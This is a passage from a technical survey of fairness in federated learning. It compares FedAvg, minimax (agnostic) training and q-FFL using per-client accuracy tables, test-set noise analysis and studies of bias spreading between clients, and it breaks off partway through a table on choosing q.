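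The same paper shows that non-convex losses can make even a weak guarantee impossible. In its example, two clients have smooth utilities, but each gets a positive utility only from models near its own end of the range, so no model gives both a positive utility. The paper proposes replacing utilities with each client's ranking of the possible models. A group can veto a model if its members all prefer a large enough share of the other possible models, and larger groups need a smaller share. Under very mild conditions, which neural networks meet, there is a model that no group can veto, up to an arbitrarily small tolerance. This guarantee is weaker. A single client among ten is sure only of a model about as good as the worst tenth of all possible ones, which may be useless because most possible settings of a neural network's parameters are.

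### Fairness between demographic groups

Fairness between clients is different from group fairness, which concerns people with different sensitive attributes such as sex or race, whichever client holds their data. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues) measures group fairness in two ways. Equal opportunity compares how often the model gives a positive prediction to people in each group whose true label is positive. Statistical parity makes the same comparison for everyone in each group, regardless of their true label. On both measures, a difference of zero is fair.

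A model can be fair between clients without being fair between demographic groups, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two hospitals each have equal numbers of ill men and ill women. A model that detects 90% of the ill men and 70% of the ill women at each hospital performs equally well at both hospitals but worse for women. A model that detects 90% of the ill patients of each sex at one hospital and 70% at the other performs equally well for men and women but worse at the second hospital.

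When groups are unevenly spread over the clients, unfairness between clients can produce unfairness between groups. Suppose the second model serves 1,000 ill women, 900 of them at the hospital with the 70% detection rate, and 1,000 ill men, 900 of them at the other hospital, where the rate is 90%. If each hospital's rate is the same for women and men, the model detects the illness in 72% of the women and 88% of the men. Ezzeldin and colleagues therefore distinguish local group fairness, which is measured within each client, from global group fairness, which is measured across all clients. The model in this example satisfies only local group fairness.

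Joining a federation can also expose a client to bias from other clients' data. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes research in which this bias made models less fair to demographic groups at clients whose own data had little bias. It spread through a few of the shared model's parameters during federated training. A hospital could therefore gain average accuracy by joining, and pass every test of fairness between clients, even though its old model would have served some of its patients better.

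## Measured differences in accuracy between clients

Without any fairness adjustment, FedAvg produces accuracy gaps between clients that range from almost nothing to dozens of percentage points. Some of these gaps are real, but others mostly reflect the test setup. Readers can rarely tell which from a results table, because it gives one accuracy figure per client, whether that client has five test examples or a thousand.

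### Gaps between naturally separate clients

Some of the most detailed per-client figures come from the size-weighted models that Li and colleagues used as a baseline for q-FFL. They trained these models on four datasets:

- Synthetic: 100 artificial clients, each with its own rule for labelling examples, and a linear classifier
- Vehicle: 23 sensors that record sound, vibration and infrared, and a linear model that tells two types of vehicle apart
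- Tweets: 1,101 Twitter accounts, and a recurrent network that classifies tweets as positive or negative
- Shakespeare: 31 speaking roles, and a recurrent network that predicts the next character

Ten clients took part in each round and trained for one local epoch. The researchers set aside a random tenth of each client's data for testing and repeated everything with five different splits.

| Dataset | Mean test examples per client | Average accuracy | Worst-10% | Best-10% | Standard deviation between clients |
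|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 13 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100.0% | 27 points |
| Vehicle | 190 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 17 points |
| Tweets | 5 | 65.1% | 15.9% | 100.0% | 26 points |
| Shakespeare | 375 | 51.1% | 39.7% | 72.9% | 9 points |

The sensors are the most convincing case. For the worst-served tenth of them, only two or three sensors, the shared model identifies the right type of vehicle less than half of the time, which is worse than chance. These sensors have plenty of test data. The model also fits them poorly on the training data, where the worst-10% accuracy was 49.5%, so overfitting can't be the main explanation.

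Li and colleagues also give averages that weight every client equally instead of every example. On the synthetic data, this lowers the average from 80.8% to 77.3%, which suggests that small clients do somewhat worse than large ones. On Shakespeare, it raises the average from 51.1% to 61.4%, so the model must predict the short roles better than the long ones. The reason is unclear, but the Shakespeare result shows that the badly served clients are not always the small ones.

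### What small test sets do to the numbers

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for every client. If each client tests it on m examples, the measured accuracies will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/m). The table shows typical results with many such clients.

| Test examples per client | Standard deviation | Worst-10% accuracy | Best-10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
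| 10 | 13 points | 56% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 points | 73% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 78% | 82% |

With ten test examples per client, measured accuracy differs by 44 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring clients, although their true accuracy is the same. The average over all clients is still about right, so it doesn't reveal the error.

It is possible to correct for this, at least roughly. If client k has true accuracy a_k and m_k test examples, the variance between clients that an experimenter should expect to measure is about

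(variance of the true accuracies) + (mean over clients of a_k(1 − a_k)/m_k)

For the sensors, the second term accounts for only about 6 of the 291 squared percentage points of measured variance, so nearly all of the spread comes from real differences in accuracy between clients. On the synthetic data, it accounts for about a fifth of the variance.

In the tweet data, each account has only about five test tweets, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of about 21 points, compared with the 26 that Li and colleagues measured. Subtracting this noise leaves a real standard deviation of very roughly 15 points. As a check, the standard deviation on the training data, which has about 42 tweets per account, is 17 points, or about 15 after the same correction. If the true accuracies follow a bell curve with this spread, the worst-served tenth of accounts has an accuracy of nearly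 40%, which is still poor but far above the measured 15.9%.

Experimenters usually set aside a fixed share of each client's data for testing, so the clients with the least training data also have the smallest test sets. Small clients will therefore appear by chance at both ends of a ranking by accuracy, including in the top 10%. Anyone who looks only at the bottom will find many small clients there and may conclude that the model is less accurate for them.

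A control experiment can separate real differences in accuracy between clients from chance. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025) point out in *Fairness Regularization in Federated Learning* that when all clients draw their data from the same distribution, the shared model has the same expected loss on a new example from any of them, so FedAvg is already fair in expectation. An experimenter could therefore shuffle all the examples, redistribute them to clients of the same sizes as before, and repeat the training. Any remaining spread in accuracy between clients would be noise, and the spread in the original experiment would have to be clearly larger to indicate real differences.

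Under pure quantity skew, clients' data come from the same distribution and differ only in amount, so a shared model has the same expected accuracy for all clients, however small some of them are. Compared with training alone, though, a small client can gain far more accuracy from the shared model than a large one.

### Separating hard data from a bad fit

Training a separate model on a client's data alone is the most direct way to tell whether a shared model performs poorly for that client because its data is hard or because the model is shared. Mohri and colleagues did this with two pairs of clients. They trained the shared models on the pooled data, without local steps between averages, so client drift did not affect the results.

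The first pair of clients comes from Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One client held the data for the 413 people with doctorates, and the other held the data for the remaining 32,148. The model was a logistic regression. For the second pair, the model was a recurrent network trained to predict the next word. One client had about 300,000 short sentences of film dialogue, and the other had about 50,000 longer sentences from written documents. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

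| Client | Shared model | Model trained on this client alone |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 69.6% accuracy | 73.6% accuracy |
| People without doctorates | 82.2% accuracy | 82.3% accuracy |
| Documents | perplexity 97.0 | perplexity 84.0 |
| Film dialogue | perplexity 62.5 | perplexity 61.0 |

The shared census model is 12.6 points less accurate for people with doctorates. With a separate model for each group, the difference would still be 8.7 points. In the language example, the two clients' losses differ by 0.44 under the shared model and by 0.32 under separate models. In both cases, around 70% of the gap would remain without a shared model. Some of this may be due to limited data, since 413 people are not many to train on. The rest suggests that the task is harder for these clients.

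Sharing a model worsens performance almost entirely for the smaller client. Accuracy falls by 4 points for people with doctorates and barely changes for everyone else. Cross-entropy worsens by about 0.14 on documents, six times as much as on film dialogue. The 413 people with doctorates also had hardly any influence on the model. It was right for 69.5% of people with doctorates when trained without those 413, and for 69.6% when trained with them.

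Mohri and colleagues give a margin of ±0.35 points for the shared model's accuracy on people with doctorates. This margin reflects variation over 50 repeated training runs and doesn't include the error that comes from testing on few people. If doctorates are as rare in the test data as in the training data, 10,000 test people would include only about 127 with doctorates, and their measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 points. The comparison between two models is more reliable because both are tested on the same people.

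### Under label skew, client gaps are class gaps

Mohri and colleagues' third experiment used Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They took the three categories that a simple classifier had recognised least accurately and gave each to a separate client, which is the most extreme label skew possible. A logistic regression trained on the pooled data recognised 71.2% of shirts, 87.8% of pullovers and 86.2% of T-shirts. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 66.0%, 84.5% and 85.9%.

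In both experiments, accuracy is about 15 to 20 points lower for the shirt client than for the others, but this gap only shows that shirts are hard to recognise. One could equally well describe it as unfairness to a client or as poor accuracy on a class.

Less extreme label skew has the same property to a lesser degree. Suppose that clients differ only in their class proportions P_k(y), and that the shared model has accuracy A_y on class y. Client k's expected accuracy is then

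a_k = Σ_y P_k(y) A_y

This is a weighted mean of the class accuracies, so no client can do worse than the model's worst class or better than its best one. If an experimenter draws the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution by Hsu and colleagues' recipe, with equally common classes, there is also an exact relation between the two spreads. The variances and covariances of the proportions are 1/(1 + α) times what they would be if every client held one class at random. It follows that

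standard deviation between clients = (standard deviation between classes) / √(1 + α)

For the first set of clothing results, the standard deviation between classes is 7.5 points. If each client has only one class, the standard deviation between clients is also 7.5 points. It would be 5.3 points at α = 1, 2.3 at α = 10 and 0.7 at α = 100. When the experimenter divides the data one class at a time, as many later papers do, α in this formula should be multiplied by the number of classes.

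The formula treats the model as fixed. In practice, stronger skew also makes the model's accuracy less equal across classes, because local training suppresses the classes that most clients lack. As α falls, the gap between clients therefore grows both because each client depends on fewer classes and because the model gets worse at some of them. Client accuracies alone don't separate these two effects, but adding per-class accuracies shows how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the way the experimenter divided the data.

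The formula can also make measurements more precise. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, but the dataset has no separate test images for each client. They measured the model's accuracy on each class using the common test set, which has 1,000 images per class, and weighted the results by each client's class proportions. This avoids the noise of tiny test sets. It works because the experimenters created the skew by varying only the class proportions, so each client's cat images are a random sample of all the cat images in the dataset. With data from hospitals or phones, the method would hide any differences between clients' images or sentences within the same class.

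### What pooled benchmarks can tell

Most benchmarks for non-IID data report pooled accuracy, and they broadly agree on which kinds of skew reduce it most. In *The OARF Benchmark Suite* (2020), label skew and quantity skew both reduced accuracy in an image-classification task, but quantity skew reduced it less, and increasing its severity had a smaller effect.

*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) introduced NIID-Bench, a benchmark with six ways of dividing a dataset among clients. According to the paper, earlier studies had each covered only some kinds of skew, so their results could not be compared directly. The benchmark tested FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD, and none was best in every case.

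In *Benchmarking FedAvg and FedCurv for Image Classification Tasks*, Casella, Esposito and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18, a larger network than many early experiments used, with ten clients. They tested three kinds of label skew on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CT images of organs. Giving each client exactly two classes lowered accuracy the most, followed by McMahan and colleagues' sorted shards and then by a class-by-class Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5. Quantity skew had a mild effect. The order of the label skews is roughly what one would expect, because two random images from the same client show the same class about half the time under either of the first two splits but only about a quarter of the time under the Dirichlet split.

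In their experiments on IID data, where every client held the same kind of random sample, the amount of local training had a large effect on pooled accuracy. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached 54.9% with one local epoch per round, 74.0% with ten and 78.9% with thirty. This 24-point difference is as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to skew, so comparing results from two papers is of little use unless their clients trained for similar lengths of time.

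*Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, finds that researchers still do not agree on which ways of dividing the data are sufficient for testing a new method. It also finds that label skew dominates the research, and warns that this may lead people to overlook other kinds of skew. The warning seems right, especially for derivative studies on MNIST, since real hospitals differ from each other in much more than their mix of diagnoses.

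Work on fairness sometimes relies on pooled scores. *FEDABOOST* (Kasthuri Arachchige, Boeva and Abghari, 2025) defines a fairer model as one whose performance varies less between clients. It reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.87 for FedAvg trained on MNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2. But this score comes from a validation set that merges a fifth of every client's data, so it doesn't show how much performance varied between clients.

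### Clients that would do better alone

A client can get high accuracy from the shared model and still be worse off than with a model trained only on its own data. Yu and colleagues counted such clients among 80,000 Reddit users who had each written between 150 and 500 posts in November 2017. They trained a recurrent network with 10 million parameters to predict the next word in these posts, running FedAvg for 5,000 rounds with 100 equally weighted users in each. For comparison, they also trained the same kind of network from scratch on each user's own posts. The test data were the last tenth of each user's posts.

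The shared model was less accurate than the local-only model for 7,377 users, or 9.2%. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, this happened to only one of 100 clients. The difference is not surprising, because Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 split was only mildly skewed. They divided the images one class at a time with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, so two images from one client show the same class about 19% of the time, compared with 10% for IID data.

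As an estimate for word prediction in general, the count of 7,377 could be too low, because a network with 10 million parameters is a poor choice for learning from a few hundred posts, and a smaller local model might have beaten the shared one for more users. It could also be too high, since the experiment left out people who write little, and their local models would have been even worse. The count is also noisy because some users had only about 100 words of test text, and at 20% accuracy the standard error for 100 words is 4 percentage points.

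These users' average accuracy under the shared model was 20.3%, slightly above the overall average of 20.0%, so they would not have appeared in a list of badly served clients. Yu and colleagues found that such users tended to write few and simple words in sentences very unlike everyone else's, such as one phrase repeated over and over. A local model quickly learns this habit and can then predict the text easily. The users with the lowest accuracy also wrote few and simple words, but Yu and colleagues think that their sentences resembled other people's and that they had too little data. These low-accuracy users gained from the shared model.

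Ranking clients by accuracy can identify quite different clients than ranking them by loss gap. Someone who wants to help the worst-served tenth would use the loss-gap ranking, while someone worried about clients leaving would use the accuracy ranking.

Yu and colleagues also retrained the shared model without the 7,377 users. Average accuracy over all 80,000 users barely changed, and accuracy for the excluded users fell from 20.3% to 20.1%. The shared model had learned very little specific to these users, so their departure would barely have reduced accuracy for the others.

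The remedy that Yu and colleagues tested is local adaptation, in which each user continues to train the finished shared model on their own data. They tried four versions:

- training all parameters further
- training only the top layer
- training with a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to the shared task
- training with a penalty for giving different outputs from the shared model

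After adaptation, the local-only model was still better for only 28 of the 79,097 users included. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The count of 28 appears to use whichever adaptation method worked best for each user on the test data, so it is probably somewhat optimistic, but even a much larger count would be a great improvement on the 7,377 before adaptation. Training only the top layer, the simplest method, gave the best overall results for the plain FedAvg model.

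Adaptation helped users with poor local models most, and they had already benefited from the shared model, so it did not even out the gains between users. Users whose local models had beaten the shared model improved less, but nearly always enough to overtake those local models. Because adaptation gives each user a different model, the results do not show that a single model could have served them all.

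Erraji and colleagues measured loss gaps under much stronger label skew. They divided EMNIST among ten clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and trained a linear classifier with FedAvg. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight, was 69%. Average loss gaps ranged from −0.46 for the client that gained most to +0.11 for the client that gained least. If the loss is cross-entropy, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the shared model gives the true class is about 58% higher than the local-only model's for the first client and about 10% lower for the second.

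The evidence that any client lost is weak, though. The +0.11 figure has a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, so in some runs every client may have gained. The largest of ten noisy gaps also tends to be too high, just as the accuracy of the worst-served tenth tends to be too low. The evidence that the clients' gains differed widely is stronger.

In Erraji and colleagues' experiment with clean and ambiguous digits, every client gained from FedAvg, with gaps ranging from −0.08 to −0.88. Both experiments suggest that, at least on these small datasets, clients differ mainly in how much they benefit from taking part in FedAvg, and that outright losses are rarer.

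### Local and pooled test data can give opposite answers

Comparing the shared model with one that a client trains alone depends heavily on the test data, and under strong label skew the comparison can become almost meaningless. In the clothing experiment, a client with only shirts could use a model that always predicts "shirt". This would be 100% accurate on the client's own data, compared with 71.2% for the shared model. Mohri and colleagues left local-only models out of that experiment because the client's identity already determines the label.

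Dirichlet splits have the same problem. The chance that two random images from a client show the same class is the sum of the squared class proportions, which is never larger than the largest proportion. At α = 0.1 in Hsu and colleagues' recipe, this chance is 92% on average, so always predicting a client's most common class is right at least 92% of the time on average. Hsu and colleagues' network reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained centrally. On local data, even that model would seem worse than the constant prediction for most clients, although the constant prediction would score only 10% on a common test set with ten equal classes.

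The way accuracy is measured can change which model appears better for a client. Suppose 90% of a client's images are cats and the rest are dogs. A shared model recognises 80% of each, while the client's own model recognises 98% of the cats and 20% of the dogs. The client's own model is more accurate across all images (90.2% against 80%), but less accurate when cats and dogs are weighted equally (59% against 80%).

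| Test data | Shared model | Local-only model |
|---|---|---|
| The client's own mix (90% cats) | 80% | 90% |
| Equal numbers of cats and dogs | 80% | 59% |

The first row is the right comparison if the client's future images will be like its past ones and all mistakes matter equally. If the dogs stand for a rare disease, neither row is a good guide, and the client would do better to look at accuracy on each class and decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

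The choice of test data also affects how effective a remedy appears. A method that moves each client's model towards that client's most common classes will score well on local test data and poorly on a balanced test set. Per-class accuracies would show this, and computing them requires no extra training.

### Bias that spreads from one client to others

Accuracy can be similar across clients while other properties of the model get worse for some of them. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023), the clients are the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, and the tasks are to predict people's income, public health coverage and employment from census data. Each client had 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing, so the accuracies are fairly precise. For income, FedAvg raised average accuracy from 73.8% for models trained only on each client's own data to 78.5%, close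 to the 78.7% of a model trained centrally on all the data. Almost every client gained by a similar amount, which counts as a success by the usual measures of fairness between clients.

Chang and Shokri then looked at differences between demographic groups within each client. One of their measures, the equalized-odds gap, is the largest difference between groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction to people with the same true label. The ideal gap is zero. The table gives averages over the clients. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which the model predicted age from photographs of celebrities.

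| Task and groups | Local-only models | Central training | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

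Chang and Shokri emphasise the harm, which is considerable for income by sex, where the gap grew by 35%. But FedAvg reduced the gap in all four comparisons on health coverage and employment, and did at least as well in them as central training. Joining a federation can therefore make a model less fair to demographic groups, but it doesn't always.

They also conclude that the federated algorithm itself introduces bias, because FedAvg's gap can be larger than that of central training on the same data. The photograph results support this best, because the gap grew from 0.222 to 0.264 even though the clients had random samples of the same data. The results for income by sex support it less, because more than half of the increase also occurs with central training, and the remaining difference of 0.021 is smaller than the variation between central training runs.

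The measured gaps by race are probably larger than the true gaps. Two thousand people in the test set are enough to compare men and women, but some racial groups are very small in some states. The measure is the largest difference between any two groups, so one group of a dozen people can determine a state's result. This should affect all three columns similarly, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual figures.

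States whose local-only models had large gaps tended to get a fairer model from FedAvg, and states with small gaps tended to get a less fair one. Some of this correlation is automatic, because giving all the clients the same model makes their gaps more alike, and a state whose local gap was large by chance will seem to improve. The correlation alone would not show that one client's bias harms another.

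For that, Chang and Shokri used a more direct test. In each round t, they recomputed the average without client i's update and checked how the gap at client j changed. Adding up the changes gives client i's influence on client j:

I_ij = Σ_t [gap at j without client i's update − gap at j with it]

A positive value means that client i's updates made the model fairer for client j. Clients with large gaps of their own tended to have a negative influence on the others, and those with small gaps a positive one. The influence of the most biased clients accumulated throughout training. This is good evidence that bias spreads through the average, although each step's measurement covers only the immediate effect of leaving out one update, not what would have happened if the client had never joined.

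The mechanism is simple in this case because sex is one of the model's inputs. Only 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters connect directly to this input. When the most biased client trained locally, these parameters grew relative to the rest, and averaging passed part of the increase on to every client. Chang and Shokri confirmed the parameters' importance by changing them in the finished income model. Multiplying them by 0.1 reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 67%. A model that did not receive sex as an input could still pick up the same bias from related inputs, but the parameters responsible would be much harder to find.

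## Objectives that give more weight to badly served clients

Equal client weights help small clients but do little for a client of ordinary size with unusual data, because the server fixes the weights before training, without using the clients' losses. Several methods instead adjust the weights during training according to each client's current loss. The most extreme is minimax training, which minimizes only the largest client loss.

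### Minimax training as a game

Mohri and colleagues call their version of minimax training agnostic federated learning, or AFL, because it makes no assumption about the mixture of client data on which people will use the model. It solves

min over w of max over λ of Σ_k λ_k F_k(w)

where the weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted mean cannot exceed the largest of its terms, so the inner maximum is simply the largest client loss. Writing it with weights turns the problem into a game between two players, one choosing the model to make the weighted loss small and the other choosing the weights to make it large. A developer who knows something about future use can also restrict the weights, for example by capping each client's share.

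Both players move a little at a time. In each step, the algorithm does three things:

1. It changes the model by −γ_w Σ_k λ_k ∇F_k(w), which is an ordinary gradient step with the current weights.
2. It adds γ_λ F_k(w) to each weight λ_k, where F_k(w) is the loss before the model changed. The weights of clients with high losses therefore grow fastest.
3. It replaces the new weights with the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to 1.

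Here γ_w and γ_λ are step sizes. In the earlier example with one parameter, nine clients have the loss w² and the tenth has (w − 1)². Suppose training starts at the FedAvg solution, w = 0.1, with equal weights of 0.1 and both step sizes set to 0.1. The weighted gradients cancel there, so w does not change in the first step. The tenth client's weight grows by 0.081 and each of the others by 0.001. Subtracting 0.009 from each weight makes the weights add up to 1 again. The tenth client then has a weight of 0.172, and the others have 0.092 each. In the next step, w moves to about 0.114.

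The game is in equilibrium when the tenth client's weight and w are both 0.5. The model parameter w stays at 0.5 because that value minimises the weighted loss, and the weights stay the same because every client has a loss of 0.25.

The algorithm returns the average of the models from all its steps. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the expected largest loss of this averaged model is within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible value after T steps. Halving this gap can therefore take four times as many steps, and each step needs communication because there are no local epochs. The server could get the loss from only one random client in each step, but the bound on the variance of that estimate grows with the square of the number of clients.

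### Why small clients weaken the guarantee

Like equal weights, minimax training can make the model depend heavily on a few examples from small clients. In Mohri and colleagues' bound on the loss on new data, the term that reflects this grows with √(s/n), where s is what they call the skewness of the weights:

s = Σ_k λ_k² / (n_k/n)

The skewness s is 1 when the weights match the clients' shares of the data. If client k has all the weight, s is n/n_k, so s/n is 1/n_k. The term containing s/n is then no smaller than it would be for a model trained on client k's examples alone. In the census experiment, s can reach 32,561/413, or about 79. If thousands of phones held 50 examples each, the guarantee for the worst-served phone would be based on 50 examples.

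Mohri and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the problem. The first is to subtract μ(s − 1) from the objective when choosing the weights, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight then moves to a small client only if its loss is high enough to offset the penalty. The second is to group similar clients and apply the minimax objective to the groups. For a phone keyboard, the groups could be native languages or the apps in which people type. Each group would have plenty of examples, but its average loss can be low even when a member is badly served, just as the average over all clients can.

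### Results of minimax training

Mohri and colleagues compared minimax training with ordinary training on the pooled data in their three experiments.

| Client | Ordinary training | Minimax training |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 69.6% accuracy | 71.5% accuracy |
| People without doctorates | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Pullovers | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| T-shirts | 86.2% | 84.9% |
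| Documents | perplexity 97.0 | perplexity 86.3 |
| Film dialogue | perplexity 62.5 | perplexity 78.5 |

The worst-served client gained in all three experiments, but the trade-off varied a lot. Accuracy over all three types of clothing rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. On the language data, the cross-entropy loss fell by 0.12 for documents but rose by 0.23 for dialogue.

The census result is the hardest to defend. Minimax training recovered about half of the four points of accuracy that people with doctorates lost by sharing a model, but overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. People with doctorates make up only 1.3% of the data. Among 10,000 people with that share of doctorates, the minimax model would make two or three fewer mistakes about people with doctorates and roughly 200 more about everyone else.

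This drop in overall accuracy may come partly from the training procedure. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own implementation, minimax training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.9% to 73.0% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. On the clothing data, they found a similar gain for shirts, from 66.0% to 71.4%, but average accuracy fell by a point, whereas it had risen in the original experiment. The objective therefore should not be expected to raise average accuracy in general.

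### Between the average and the worst client

q-FFL, the objective that Li and colleagues propose, has a parameter q that sets how strongly high losses count:

f_q(w) = Σ_k p_k F_k(w)^(q+1) / (q + 1)

By the chain rule, the objective's gradient is Σ_k p_k F_k(w)^q ∇F_k(w), so each client's gradient is multiplied by its current loss to the power q. With q = 0, this factor is 1 for every client and the objective is the ordinary average. If one client has twice the loss of another, its factor is twice as large with q = 1 and 32 times as large with q = 5. As q grows without limit, the largest loss dominates and the solution approaches the minimax one. Li and colleagues adapted the formula from α-fairness, which engineers use to divide bandwidth among the users of a wireless network.

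For the ten clients, the minimum of f_q is at

w = 1 / (1 + 9^(1/(2q+1)))

| Objective | w | Loss of each of the nine clients | Loss of the tenth client | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (average) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| q = 1 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| q = 2 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| q = 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Minimax | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Going from q = 0 to q = 1 lowers the tenth client's loss by 0.35 and raises the mean loss by 0.05. Going from q = 1 to minimax lowers the tenth client's loss by another 0.21 and raises the mean loss by another 0.11. The main argument for a moderate q over minimax training is that the first part of the improvement adds less to the mean loss than the rest.

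### What one noisy client does

Both objectives respond to a client's total loss, including any part that no model can remove. Suppose one of the nine similar clients has noisy labels, which add 1 to its loss whatever the value of w. The noise affects both objectives, but it does not change which w minimizes the ordinary average, because adding a constant to a loss leaves its gradient unchanged.

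| Objective | w without noise | w with one noisy client | Tenth client's loss with the noisy client |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (average) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| q = 1 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| q = 5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Minimax | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Under the minimax objective, the noisy client always has the largest loss, or ties for it, so the model moves to that client's optimum at w = 0. The tenth client, whose loss a better model could reduce, ends up worse off than under FedAvg. With q = 1, most of its improvement survives, but at q = 5 the noise has cancelled most of it. A higher q can therefore make the model worse for the very client it should help. (A dishonest client could get the same influence by reporting a high loss.)

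### Training with q-FedAvg

FedAvg's local training does not carry over directly to f_q. A client's ordinary loss is an average over its examples, so a small batch gives a fair estimate of the gradient. The loss raised to a power is no longer such an average. Li and colleagues get around this with q-FedAvg, which leaves the local training alone and applies the power afterwards:

1. The server picks clients at random, choosing client k with probability p_k, and sends them the model w.
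2. Each chosen client measures its loss F_k(w), and then trains for E epochs on its ordinary loss to get w_k.
3. The client multiplies its change to the model by F_k(w)^q.
4. The server combines the scaled changes.

The combined update is

w ← w − Σ_k F_k^q (w − w_k) / Σ_k [F_k^q + qL F_k^(q−1) ‖w − w_k‖²]

where the sums run over the chosen clients and L is 1 divided by a learning rate. If q is 0, every factor is 1, the second term in the denominator disappears, and the server sets w to the plain average of the returned models. For larger q, the update is a weighted average of the clients' changes, which the second term makes somewhat shorter. This is a precaution, because the gradient of a loss raised to a power can change much faster than the gradient of the loss itself. It also saves work, since the experimenter can tune L once at q = 0 and keep it for every other q.

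Li and colleagues call the use of local training in q-FedAvg a heuristic, and client drift affects q-FedAvg as it does FedAvg. On most of their datasets, q-FedAvg needed fewer rounds than a version with one gradient step per round, but it needed more on their very heterogeneous synthetic data.

A larger q can also slow training, though Li and colleagues saw no significant slowdown at the values they chose. q-FFL reached a given accuracy for the worst-served client in fewer rounds than minimax training, even when neither method used local epochs. Its advantage was larger with 23 clients than with three.

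### Results of q-FFL

For each dataset, Li and colleagues tried nine values of q between 0.001 and 15. They chose the one that most reduced the variance of accuracy between clients while keeping average validation accuracy within 1% of its value at q = 0. The averages in the table are therefore stable partly because of how they chose q.

| Dataset | Chosen q | Average, q = 0 | Average, chosen q | Worst-10%, q = 0 | Worst-10%, equal weights | Worst-10%, chosen q |
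|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 18.8% | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% | 87.7% | 43.0% | 45.4% | 69.9% |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1% | 66.5% | 15.9% | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 39.7% | 41.0% | 42.1% |

Li and colleagues summarise these results as a 45% average reduction in variance, but the four datasets support quite different conclusions.

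The improvement was clearest for the vehicle sensors. Accuracy for the worst-served 10% of sensors rose by 27 percentage points, while accuracy for the best-served 10% fell by less than two points and the overall average did not fall. The standard deviation of accuracy across sensors dropped from 17 points to 7.

The small gain on tweets may be most of the gain that could be measured on the test data, because chance alone would keep the measured worst-10% accuracy at about 28% even if the model were equally accurate on every account. Each account has more training tweets, and on those, worst-10% accuracy rose from 36.9% to 46.0%, while average accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.2%.

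On the synthetic data, q-FFL did hardly better than equal weights for the worst-served clients, and its average accuracy was three points lower. Li and colleagues expected q-FFL to overfit less than equal weights, because it reduces a small client's influence once that client's training loss is low, whereas equal weights stay fixed. These results are weak evidence for that. At q = 1, worst-10% accuracy was 41.8% on the training data and 31.1% on the test data, a gap of 11 points, compared with 13 for equal weights and 5 for size weights.

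The fairness weights probably did not cause the Shakespeare result. At q = 0.001, a client with a thousand times the loss of another would get only 0.7% more weight, yet average accuracy on the training text fell from 72.7% to 66.7%. Stopping training at a different point could explain that drop. The gain in worst-10% accuracy on the test text is also about as large as the variation between runs.

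A similar problem affects one of the comparisons with minimax training. On the census data, q-FFL with q = 0.01 raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.9% to 74.1%, more than minimax training did. But at this q, doubling a client's loss raises its factor by only 0.7%, so the gain more likely came from having both clients take part in every round. q-FedAvg applies the weights p_k only through its random choice of clients, so when both take part, the client with the 413 people with doctorates counts as much as the client with the other 32,148 people.

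The comparison on clothing is easier to interpret because the three clients are about the same size. q-FFL with q = 15 reached 74.7% accuracy on shirts, compared with 71.4% for minimax training. An exact minimax solution minimizes the largest client loss on the training data, so q-FFL's advantage suggests that the minimax training had not fully converged. The standard deviation between runs for shirts was also much larger with minimax training, at 4.2 points compared with 0.9 for q-FFL.

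### Choosing q

Li and colleagues' results for several values of q on the synthetic data show where more emphasis on fairness stops helping.

| q | Average | Worst-10% | Best-10% | Standard deviation between clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100.0% | 27 points |
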